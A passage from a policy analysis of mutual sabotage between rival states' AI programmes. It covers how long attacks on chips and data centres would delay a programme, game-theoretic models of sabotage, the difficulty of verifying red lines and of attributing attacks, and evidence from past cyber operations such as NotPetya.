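Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal partly on the claim that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. But a sabotaged project may also recover easily. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear programmes, because scientists and designs can survive the bombing of a building. How long an attack delays an AI project depends on how many chips it destroys, how fast the owner can replace them, and what survives elsewhere.

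Advanced chips are hard to replace because so few companies make them. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage lists Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands as the main links in the supply chain, and notes that the most advanced factories require enormous investment. An American company that lost a data centre could order replacements from Nvidia, though it might have to wait. A Chinese company would also have to get round export controls, so the same attack would probably set China back for longer than the United States. Brundage thinks China may come to make a larger share of the world's chips. That would let it recover faster, but separate supply chains would also let each country attack the other's without damaging its own.

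Spare capacity can shorten the delay considerably. Suppose a programme loses two-thirds of its chips just before a three-month training run. If the remaining third can do the same work, the run takes nine months, a delay of six. If the programme loses only half its chips, the delay is three months. Brundage adds that a country may operate data centres in other countries, and that it is sometimes unclear who controls them. An attacker might miss the chips there, or hesitate to strike them because they are in a third country.

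Better methods would also help a programme to recover. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continued, a programme that lost nine-tenths of its chips would finish soonest by improving its methods for about 11 months and then training for another 11. It would finish after 22 months instead of three, a delay of about 19 months. This assumes that the programme buys no new chips, but also that the loss doesn't slow its research. The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers need chips for experiments. It would be badly wrong if AI research were fully automated, because the researchers themselves would run on the chips. An attack might then cause a much longer delay.

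The same trend would make each new attack harder. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, an equally dangerous run of the same length would need about 1,200 in four years. The attacker would have to find many more possible sites, most of them smaller and less conspicuous. Brundage makes a related point about know-how, which lets a developer get more out of its chips. Destroying the chips would not destroy this knowledge if the staff and their records survived.

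Saved copies matter most if the attack comes late, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. So if an attacker waits for clear proof that a model is dangerous, destroying the data centre may no longer remove the danger.

Cyberattacks may produce the shortest delays. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. He thinks AI could change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts that has limited such operations. AI might also help defenders, so it is hard to say whether future sabotage would cause longer delays. Based on the record so far, a state that relied on quiet cyberattacks should expect one of the shorter delays in the table.

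### What the victim would need in order to stop

Even a successful attack might not end the conflict, because the victim must also be willing to leave things as they are. If the attack delays the victim's programme by three weeks, the victim has little reason to fight, but the attacker has little reason to stop. If it delays the programme by five years, the attacker may be satisfied, but the victim now has a commitment problem of its own.

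Suppose the victim had expected its chance of winning a war to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The attack halts its programme while the attacker's continues, so it now expects its chance to fall to 0.1. The same prospect drove the attacker to act. If open war would be too destructive, the victim will find sabotage as attractive as the attacker did. The attacker may insist that it only wanted to restore the balance, but it cannot make a binding promise about its future conduct, just as the victim could not before the attack.

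Both sides would be most likely to stop if the attack left their programmes roughly level, because neither would then expect a sudden loss of power and each could hope to keep up. But the attacker would have to do enough damage to avoid being left behind without doing so much that it put the victim in danger, and sabotage is poorly suited to that kind of precision.

An attacker could make both sides more likely to stop after a narrow attack by giving something up itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. In European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to allow its rivals compensating gains. A state that disabled a rival's training run could similarly halt its own most advanced run, or let inspectors confirm that it was not using the delay to pull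 ahead. This is some of the restraint that Mazarr wants the two countries to promise before any attack.

The victim would find it harder to accept terms that weakened it further. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared he might use the islands to press for more. If an attacker demanded that the victim surrender some chips before it would end its sabotage, the victim would have the same suspicion, because each concession would leave it less able to resist the next demand.

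### Which state is likely to attack

In a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They considered it more likely if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent one. The most likely attacker would thus be a leader that already had AGI and wanted to keep its rival from getting it. Most discussions of sabotage assume instead that a state that is falling behind will attack the leader.

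Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which their analysis rests: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. That conflict could be a war, or it could consist of the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

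The first three correspond roughly to parts of the simple model: the fall from p₁ to p₂, the length of the delay, and c. But the model takes the fourth for granted by assuming that a stronger rival will always concede as little as it can. The commitment problem is dangerous mainly between states that already expect intolerable demands from each other. Britain, for example, is unlikely to sabotage an American data centre however far ahead the United States gets, because it does not expect the United States to make such demands.

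Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and will give a lasting lead to whoever develops it first. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has less reason to attack, because it still has time to catch up. Clark concludes that the risk may depend on whether national leaders believe in AGI, so an adviser who convinces a president that AI will transform the world may also make an attack more likely.

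Confidence that an attack would stay limited could also make one more likely. In the passage that Clark quotes, leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect a decisive and irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies, and think they can prevent it by force without starting a general war. A government that was sure any attack would lead to general war would have little reason to try one.

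The most plausible reason a leader would be more likely to attack than a state that is behind is that it has better evidence and better tools. The leader knows that AGI is possible because it has built one, and it may be able to use the system to plan an attack and defend against the response. A state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, and if its attack failed, it would have provoked a country that was about to become much stronger. The nuclear age offers some support for both parts of the finding. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb, but the American monopoly ended in 1949 without a war.

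An attack by the leader would be harder to end than one by a state that is behind, which could stop once it had caught up. A leader protecting a monopoly would have to keep attacking indefinitely, because the cost of building an AGI keeps falling and more countries become able to build one every year. It would need the repeated attacks that make the totals in the table so high, and some might be against new rivals that had no quarrel with it before. The rivals would see that the leader intended to keep them permanently weaker, so it would be very hard to persuade them to accept a limited loss.

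Their low estimate also applies only to war, and an attack on an AI programme need not become a war. The working paper compared the chances of preventive *war*, but the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive *attacks*, while still rating the probability of war as low. One can therefore accept that war is unlikely and still think that covert sabotage is quite likely.

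### Why game models and political judgment disagree

In Philip Root's game models, which RAND published in June 2026, mutual sabotage looks like the normal state of affairs. It is the equilibrium in the simplest version, and some invented payoffs show why. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each state then gets 1 more by sabotaging than by holding back, whatever the other does.

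Root found that repeating such a game made the rivalry worse, even though repetition should help, because each state can threaten to answer sabotage with more sabotage. If the game is played every year with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, holding back forever is worth 30, while sabotaging now and facing retaliation every year afterwards is worth only 22.

Fearon's article suggests one reason why the prospect of repeated interaction may not prevent an attack. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A threat of later punishment is useless, because the victim will be dead. If winning the AI race gives one state permanent control, the loser will be similarly unable to punish it. But if sabotage only causes delays, the attacker would have to repeat it, and the other side would always have another chance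 to retaliate. A patient state would therefore have a lot to lose by starting.

A model's predictions also depend on which choices it allows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise describes two countries caught in a trap, but they can only choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI, and both have the same information about the benefits and risks. If being first seems worth more than the added risk, both are likely to speed up. If the risk seems greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Neither country sabotages the other, because the model doesn't include that option. The prediction of mutual sabotage in Root's model thus depends on his decision to include sabotage and on the payoffs he gave it.

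Both models suggest that shared dangers can help. Root's last version adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, and he finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This is more hopeful than the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where fear of a catastrophe restrains nobody because the rival will run the risk anyway. The difference is whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. It can if the other state does the same, but a state that holds back alone may gain nothing.

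Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, approach the question through history and political judgment, and give three reasons why leaders may not act at all. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's AI programme may be impossible, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. And the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

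Disbelief may be the least durable of these. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A politician can say this without being ready to bomb anyone, but China's leader might believe he means it. The nuclear argument is stronger, and it fits the calculation in which a war costing more than 3.1 deters even a state facing collapse. But it applies mainly to open strikes and does not rule out covert sabotage. Doubt about whether cyberattacks would work could also lead a government to attempt several instead of none.

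Rendall and colleagues also describe when leaders might take the risk. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

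Secret sabotage could make such a crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which would add Fearon's other cause of war, misjudgment due to hidden information, to the commitment problem. The attacker could correct the mistake only by revealing the sabotage, which would let the victim repair the damage.

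In Root's game, states know what they would gain from sabotage and choose it whenever it benefits them, whereas the leaders whom Rendall and colleagues describe are unsure that superintelligence is possible and afraid of nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash fall between the two, arguing that the likelihood of an attack depends on what leaders believe. If a rival's AI began to improve rapidly and visibly, much of the doubt that now restrains leaders would disappear, and they would behave more like the players in Root's game. They would also have very little time. A government in that position would probably not start with a small covert attack that might delay its rival by three months, and would lean towards whatever seemed likely to cause the longest delay.

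## Whether the danger, and the limits of an attack, can be verified

Leaders who have very little time to act must rely on what their intelligence services believe about a rival's project, and those services may be wrong. Before attacking, a government needs to know that the project has crossed a red line. Afterwards, the victim needs to know who attacked it and whether the attacker means to go any further.

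A mistake about how dangerous a project is, who attacked it, or how far the attack will go can widen the conflict. An attacker that misjudges a project may provoke retaliation over work that threatened nobody. A victim that blames the wrong country can draw that country into the conflict. Even if it blames the right one, it may mistake a single act of sabotage for the start of a war and respond accordingly.

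### How often an alarm would be right

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments would misjudge each other's projects. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, because new algorithms, new model designs and better use of training data could matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and to involve many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying could also provoke a rival, since an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

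In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The opposite error would be missing a powerful new model design until China had already won. He worries that fear of missing something will push both sides towards attacking early. Each may expect the other to strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to strike first.

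False alarms could outnumber true ones if most suspicious-looking projects are harmless. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suspected projects are dangerous. A warning system that catches 90 per cent of these raises 45 true alarms. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 950 harmless projects, it raises 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32 per cent, are right. For 90 per cent to be right, a system that still caught 45 dangerous projects could raise only 5 false alarms, which means flagging about 0.5 per cent of harmless projects instead of 10 per cent.

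If a second, independent system with the same error rates confirmed an alarm, the chance that the alarm was right would rise to about 81 per cent. But an analyst looking at satellite images and another looking at customs records might both mistake a big cloud computing service for a dangerous project, because it uses a lot of chips and electricity. Their agreement would then add little evidence. Waiting for two alarms from independent systems would also raise the share of dangerous projects missed from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

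Leaders might not wait for a second alarm. Let B be the benefit to a government of stopping a dangerous project, and H the harm it suffers from attacking a harmless one. If attacks always work, the government gains on average by attacking whenever the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds H/(H + B). If B is ten times H, this threshold is 9 per cent. The government would then attack after every alarm, and about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects. If B is a hundred times H, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the government would attack any suspected project without waiting for an alarm.

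Even then, the government would spare a project that the system had cleared, because only 5 of the 860 projects that set off no alarm (0.6 per cent) are dangerous. This advantage of inspections is missing from Arnold's argument. The system can give a frightened government a good reason to leave most projects alone, even if it is too unreliable to be a good reason for attacking any of them.

### Proposed red lines and the evidence of late 2026

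Outsiders may not be very good at estimating how much computation AI models use, even though a limit on computation looks like the easiest red line to check. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation its models need. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he put most of the models the company had released that year below 10²⁶ calculations each, and many of them far below. These included some that had advanced the frontier.

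About 32,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁶ calculations in three months if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, they would draw about 45 megawatts. The largest AI data centres are many times bigger, and an analyst who watched only those could miss a training run of this size. Foreign analysts could also raise a false alarm. If they estimated a run of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations at three times its true size, they would think it had broken a limit of 10²⁶ when it had used only half the limit.

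On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish was describing most of the released models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and that everything depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. The reply seems right. The ceiling of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would still cover a model close to that size, though a red line at 10²⁶ would not have covered most of what Anthropic released in 2026.

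Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, where it is much harder to observe whether a red line has been crossed. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently had an unusually good view of how close one company was to automating its research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

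If a treaty had set its red line at a doubling of the earlier pace of research, METR could not have told with any confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it, and Anthropic had trouble telling too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2, while the private version called a greater speed-up plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

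A foreign spy who stole the private report would have got the company's best guess, including any mistakes in it. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report of February 2026 had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion.

Watching the company's data centres would not have revealed the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, which supports Arnold's complaint about the usual proxies. Following the company's product releases would not have been enough either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump,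 and that this explanation fails only when the models Anthropic had kept for internal use are included.

Outsiders could not check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic would presumably be even more reluctant to show it to Chinese inspectors.

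In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested instead measuring a model's loss in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. Developers would promise not to go below agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, compared with 0.022 a year from 2022. A government that relied on published figures would have learned of this sevenfold acceleration about nine months after it began.

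Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model trained never to use the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but be hardly less capable. They still think that such limits would do some good.

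Pachocki proposed these limits as voluntary restraint between companies, and they suit that purpose better than they would suit MAIM. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so a foreign government could not repeat the test. A limit would be a poor basis for sabotage if only the project's owner could tell whether the project had crossed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure, so direct tests of what models can do are no easy substitute.

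### What outsiders could check

Governments have several ways to look at a rival's programme, and most of them reveal more about the equipment than about the work.

| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where a data centre is, how large it is and roughly how much power it could use | Who is using it and for what | In routine use |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a registered chip is | What the chip is doing, or where unregistered chips are | Feasible, but untested against a state determined to cheat |
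| Usage records signed by the chips | How much computation they have done, and perhaps what kind | Anything done on other chips | Proposed for AI treaties; none uses them |
| On-site inspection | Equipment, records and what staff are willing to explain | Other sites, and whatever the host withholds | Well established for nuclear material, experimental for AI |
| Inspection by AI | Simple answers about secret code | Code that the owner never submits | Speculative |
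| Espionage | Plans, methods and test results | Whether the stolen information is complete or planted | Very mature, but unreliable |

A research group can learn a lot about an AI data centre without special access. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI equipment. This made it one of China's largest AI data centres, but it had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

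They had to infer what the campus was for. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, but the campus probably has many users, and a government planning an attack would want to know who they were. The site's modest size is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a training run that needs 45 megawatts would use less than a sixth of Horinger's capacity. The share would be larger with Huawei's chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's.

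Estimates for China as a whole are much less reliable. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published figures for Chinese data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and estimated the total at over 24 gigawatts, which would make Horinger about 1 per cent of it. An analyst can describe a known site quite well and still have little idea how many other sites matter.

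Chip location checks could help find missing equipment. A trusted server sends a coded signal, and the chip sends back a reply that only that chip could produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The check would expose chips moved from a registered data centre to another country. But a chip in the right building might still be training a forbidden model, and China would have to build the same feature into its own chips.

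In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a scheme that combines usage records with inspections. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about every training run above a certain size. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for an inspection if they did not match. The agreement would make surprises less likely without limiting AI development, so governments might accept it more readily than a ban.

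Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number from a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismology. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

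Inspectors also learn things they don't need to know. Daley expects better AI analysis to make this worse, because it would let inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records. The host would then want to hand over less. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could point to the gaps and demand more access, which the host would have even more reason to refuse.

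METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how an on-site inspection might go when the host is cooperative. It took more than eleven weeks. In that time, a company progressing at twice its former speed would have made about as much progress as it used to make in five months. The evaluators studied records and talked to staff, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing resources between safety and capabilities. Counting the chips in a building would be much quicker, so a treaty based on chips could probably rely on much shorter visits.

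Companies may become more open than this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company uses its computing resources. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. That could give governments earlier warning, but only about companies that took part.

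Hendrycks and colleagues expect their proposed AI inspectors to become useful in the more distant future, when developers need fewer chips or can spread the work over more sites. Arnold objects that such tools may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. The two governments would also have to agree on who built the inspector and who checked it for tampering. That could be nearly as hard as agreeing on human inspectors, especially if the inspector was one of the world's most capable AI systems.

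Espionage remains the only way to learn about plans a rival wants to hide, and it would probably leave the two sides unequally informed. Arnold considers Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate than American ones, although the models Chinese companies publish reveal something about their progress. He also expects states to spread false information to appear further behind than they are. An American government with poor sources inside Chinese companies would depend more on pictures of buildings, so it would be more likely to mistake a cloud computing service for a bid for dominance.

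### Whether inspections require a threat

Abecassis called MAIM circular because a state needs the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but needs inspections to justify the threat. His essay for MIRI also describes how a rival could exploit poor information through "salami slicing", moving towards fully automated research in steps so small that no single one clearly crosses the line. An observer with imperfect evidence never finds a good moment to object, and may eventually respond to a minor step because it has grown anxious about how far the rival has come.

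A government that demanded inspections anyway would be wrong to treat a refusal as proof of guilt, because harmless projects have secrets too. Suppose again that 5 per cent of suspected projects are dangerous. If the owners of 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 60 per cent of harmless ones refuse to let inspectors in, a refusal raises the chance that a project is dangerous to only about 7 per cent. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials took the country's long record of obstructing inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but the invaders found no stockpiles.

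The disclosures of late 2026 suggest a better way out of the circle, since OpenAI and Anthropic made them without being threatened with sabotage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Two governments might exchange information for a similar reason. In Daley's scheme, both sides benefit from early warning because surprises harm everyone, and neither has to accept a limit on its own work.

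Monitoring works only if neither side expects to win outright. Daley acknowledges that a leader who believed a large enough lead would last would have no incentive to accept it. It would then be hardest to get information from the project that others feared most.

Threats of attack could even reduce the information now available. A company that publishes its progress already takes a commercial risk, but under MAIM it would also be helping a foreign power decide when to attack it. Inspections could also help an attacker, because a report would show which building to destroy. After one act of sabotage, the victim would probably stop publishing, expel the inspectors and move its work. The attacker would then know less about the repaired programme than it had about the original, so its next attack would be more likely to hit the wrong target.

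Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spying comes first and inspections follow. That is plausible for a large, conspicuous project, but less convincing for a red line at automated research, where METR needed the owner's help and still could not give a precise answer.

### What the victim can find out

The victim of covert sabotage has to establish that an attack took place. Abecassis notes that developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before training ended. But they would notice an ordinary fault in the same way, and even finding an intruder in the network might not prove that the fault was sabotage.

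Suppose that 5 per cent of serious training failures are due to sabotage, that saboteurs always leave traces, and that foreign spies are in the network half of the time anyway. The company would then find an intruder after every case of sabotage but also after half of the ordinary failures, so finding one raises the probability of sabotage only from 5 to just under 10 per cent. If spies are always in the network, finding one gives the company no evidence about the cause. MAIM encourages states to spy on each other's AI projects, and more spying makes an attack harder to recognise.

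Once it is sure of sabotage, the government has to decide whom to blame. Few states could carry out a sophisticated attack on a leading AI company, which shortens the list of suspects. But a third country could benefit from a fight between the two leading countries, and might try to make its own attack look like the work of one of them. If the victim retaliates when it is 80 per cent sure of its suspect, it has a one-in-five chance of attacking the wrong country. Its best evidence may also come from an agent or an intercepted message, which it cannot publish without losing the source. Allies and neutral states would then have to take its word, and the accused country could call the retaliation an unprovoked attack.

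The attacker's intent is the hardest thing to verify because it concerns what the attacker will do next. The access that lets an intruder ruin one training run may also let it shut down the data centre, and the victim cannot tell from the first act whether the second will follow. Satellite images and chip records cannot show this either. The best evidence of a limited aim is the absence of further attacks, which becomes more convincing with each week that passes. A victim with backups and secure armed forces can wait for that evidence, but one that fears for its missiles or its power supply may feel it has to respond within hours.

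An attacker could reduce this uncertainty by announcing what it had done and why, but the victim's leaders could then no longer save face by staying silent, the way both superpowers stayed silent about Soviet pilots in the Korean War. Secrecy also hides any limits the attacker has set itself. A victim that sees one failed run doesn't know whether the attacker chose to stop there or is preparing something worse.

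A private message might keep the attack mostly secret. The attacker could tell the victim's leaders that it had disabled one project, name the red line the project had crossed, and promise to leave everything else alone. The victim could keep this from its public if it wanted to avoid a crisis. But the message would confirm who was responsible, and a government looking for an excuse to retaliate could publish it.

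The attacker would also need to support its promise. It could reveal where else it had access to the victim's networks, so that the victim could shut it out. This would be more credible than words alone, because an attacker that planned further sabotage would lose something valuable by revealing its access. The victim could confirm that each access point was real, but could not know whether the attacker had revealed them all.

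## What cyber operations and war games show about escalation

A victim that cannot confirm an attacker's promises will fall back on its general view of cyberattacks. Governments have so far been fairly relaxed about them, and have almost never responded with bombs. This is the main evidence for treating digital sabotage as a lesser act than a missile strike, as both Hendrycks and Stokes do. But nearly all of it comes from war games or from attacks on things that the victims could manage without for a while.

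### How governments have responded so far

Many officials expected cyber operations to cause more escalation than they have. In 2017 senior American intelligence and military leaders told Congress that states armed with cyberweapons "could be prone to preemptive attack and rapid escalation" in a crisis. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) quote this testimony in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* as an example of a widespread view that they dispute.

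Valeriano, Jensen and Maness have collected data on cyber incidents between rival states. According to a 2019 analysis in The Washington Post, such data show 20 cyber conflicts between the United States and Iran from 2000 to 2016, with Iran launching 13 operations. None of these conflicts led to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian targets instead, which let it respond without killing anyone. That year Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution described an emerging consensus that "cyberattacks aren't unusually escalatory" (Marks 2019, *The Cybersecurity 202*).

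One exception came in May 2019, when Israel, during several days of fighting with Hamas, bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. But the two sides were already firing at each other, so the air strike did not turn a digital conflict into a physical one.

Borghard and Lonergan explain why victims seldom escalate. A victim may have no suitable cyberweapon ready, since it must find a way into the right network in advance. If it has one, its effects are uncertain and often small. Using it may also expose access that the victim would rather keep for spying. Because most cyberattacks do limited harm, a military response would seem disproportionate. In their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Lonergan and Lonergan add that secrecy gives leaders "breathing room", in which calmer advisers may prevail.

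Some of these reasons apply better than others to an attack on an AI programme. Secrecy could still help prevent escalation. But an attack that disabled a leading data centre for a year would do a lot of harm, so a military response might no longer look excessive. The lack of a suitable cyberweapon also wouldn't prevent escalation if the victim's government felt it had to respond, because it would use whatever weapons it had.

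Past cyberattacks may have caused little escalation partly because they achieved so little. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Cato Institute, 2019), Valeriano and Jensen found that cyber operations had been neither escalatory nor particularly effective. They also warned that a more aggressive American cyber policy could make escalation more likely without improving results. MAIM depends on much more effective sabotage, and nobody knows whether victims would tolerate it as readily.

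### The same damage by different means

Survey experiments can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the damage, which the historical record cannot do. Kreps and Schneider ran one in 2019. Slides by Schneider (2018) describe what appears to be the same design, in which members of the American public each considered one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the type of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and its effects, from economic damage to loss of life. According to the summary in *Responding to Uncertainty*, people were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage.

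This is good evidence that people, at least in the United States, see digital and physical attacks differently. It suggests that an American president could more easily choose not to retaliate for a hacked data centre than for a bombed one, even if the loss of chips was the same. But the reason for the difference is unclear, because other research has found that people react to cyberterrorism much as they do to ordinary terrorism. If they hold back after a cyberattack because they doubt who was responsible, they could come to support retaliation as soon as the government produced convincing proof. The survey also doesn't show how the public in China would react, or what leaders would do if they thought the country's survival was at stake.

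In a survey experiment by the political scientist Lauren Sukin, Americans judged possible military strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths mattered most, but respondents preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon even when deaths and effectiveness were the same. A government might therefore face little public opposition to sabotaging a rival's AI programme with a cyberattack, which would make a first attack more likely even if retaliation was less likely.

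Some experiments suggest that cyberweapons help leaders avoid worse choices. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) argue this from an experimental war game in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*. Earlier results were more mixed. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports an online survey experiment in which 800 people chose to limit escalation only about 43 per cent of the time, and the type of government in the scenario seemed to affect their answers.

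Schneider's slides also report that war games had produced no evidence that cyber operations work well as signals. The target struggles to connect the effect with a deliberate act, and the sender sacrifices too little in a small attack to prove that it is serious. This counts against the hope, shared by Delaney and MAIM's defenders, that small attacks could warn a rival to stop. The difficulty of reading cyberattacks as signals may also explain why they provoke little anger.

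### NotPetya and damage to bystanders

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with destructive software, later named NotPetya, which it hid in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours the software had spread far beyond Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

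No country responded to NotPetya with force, even though it harmed companies in several NATO countries. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia about eight months later, American sanctions followed, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. NotPetya is therefore some of the best evidence that governments will tolerate a great deal of digital damage without using force.

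It is also a warning about narrow attacks. Russia's target was Ukraine, but the software did not stop at the border, and its victims included companies with no part in the conflict. A data centre that trains AI models may share software and network connections with hospitals, banks and customers abroad, so malicious code could spread from it in a similar way. (Stuxnet also infected computers far from its target, though it did them little harm.)

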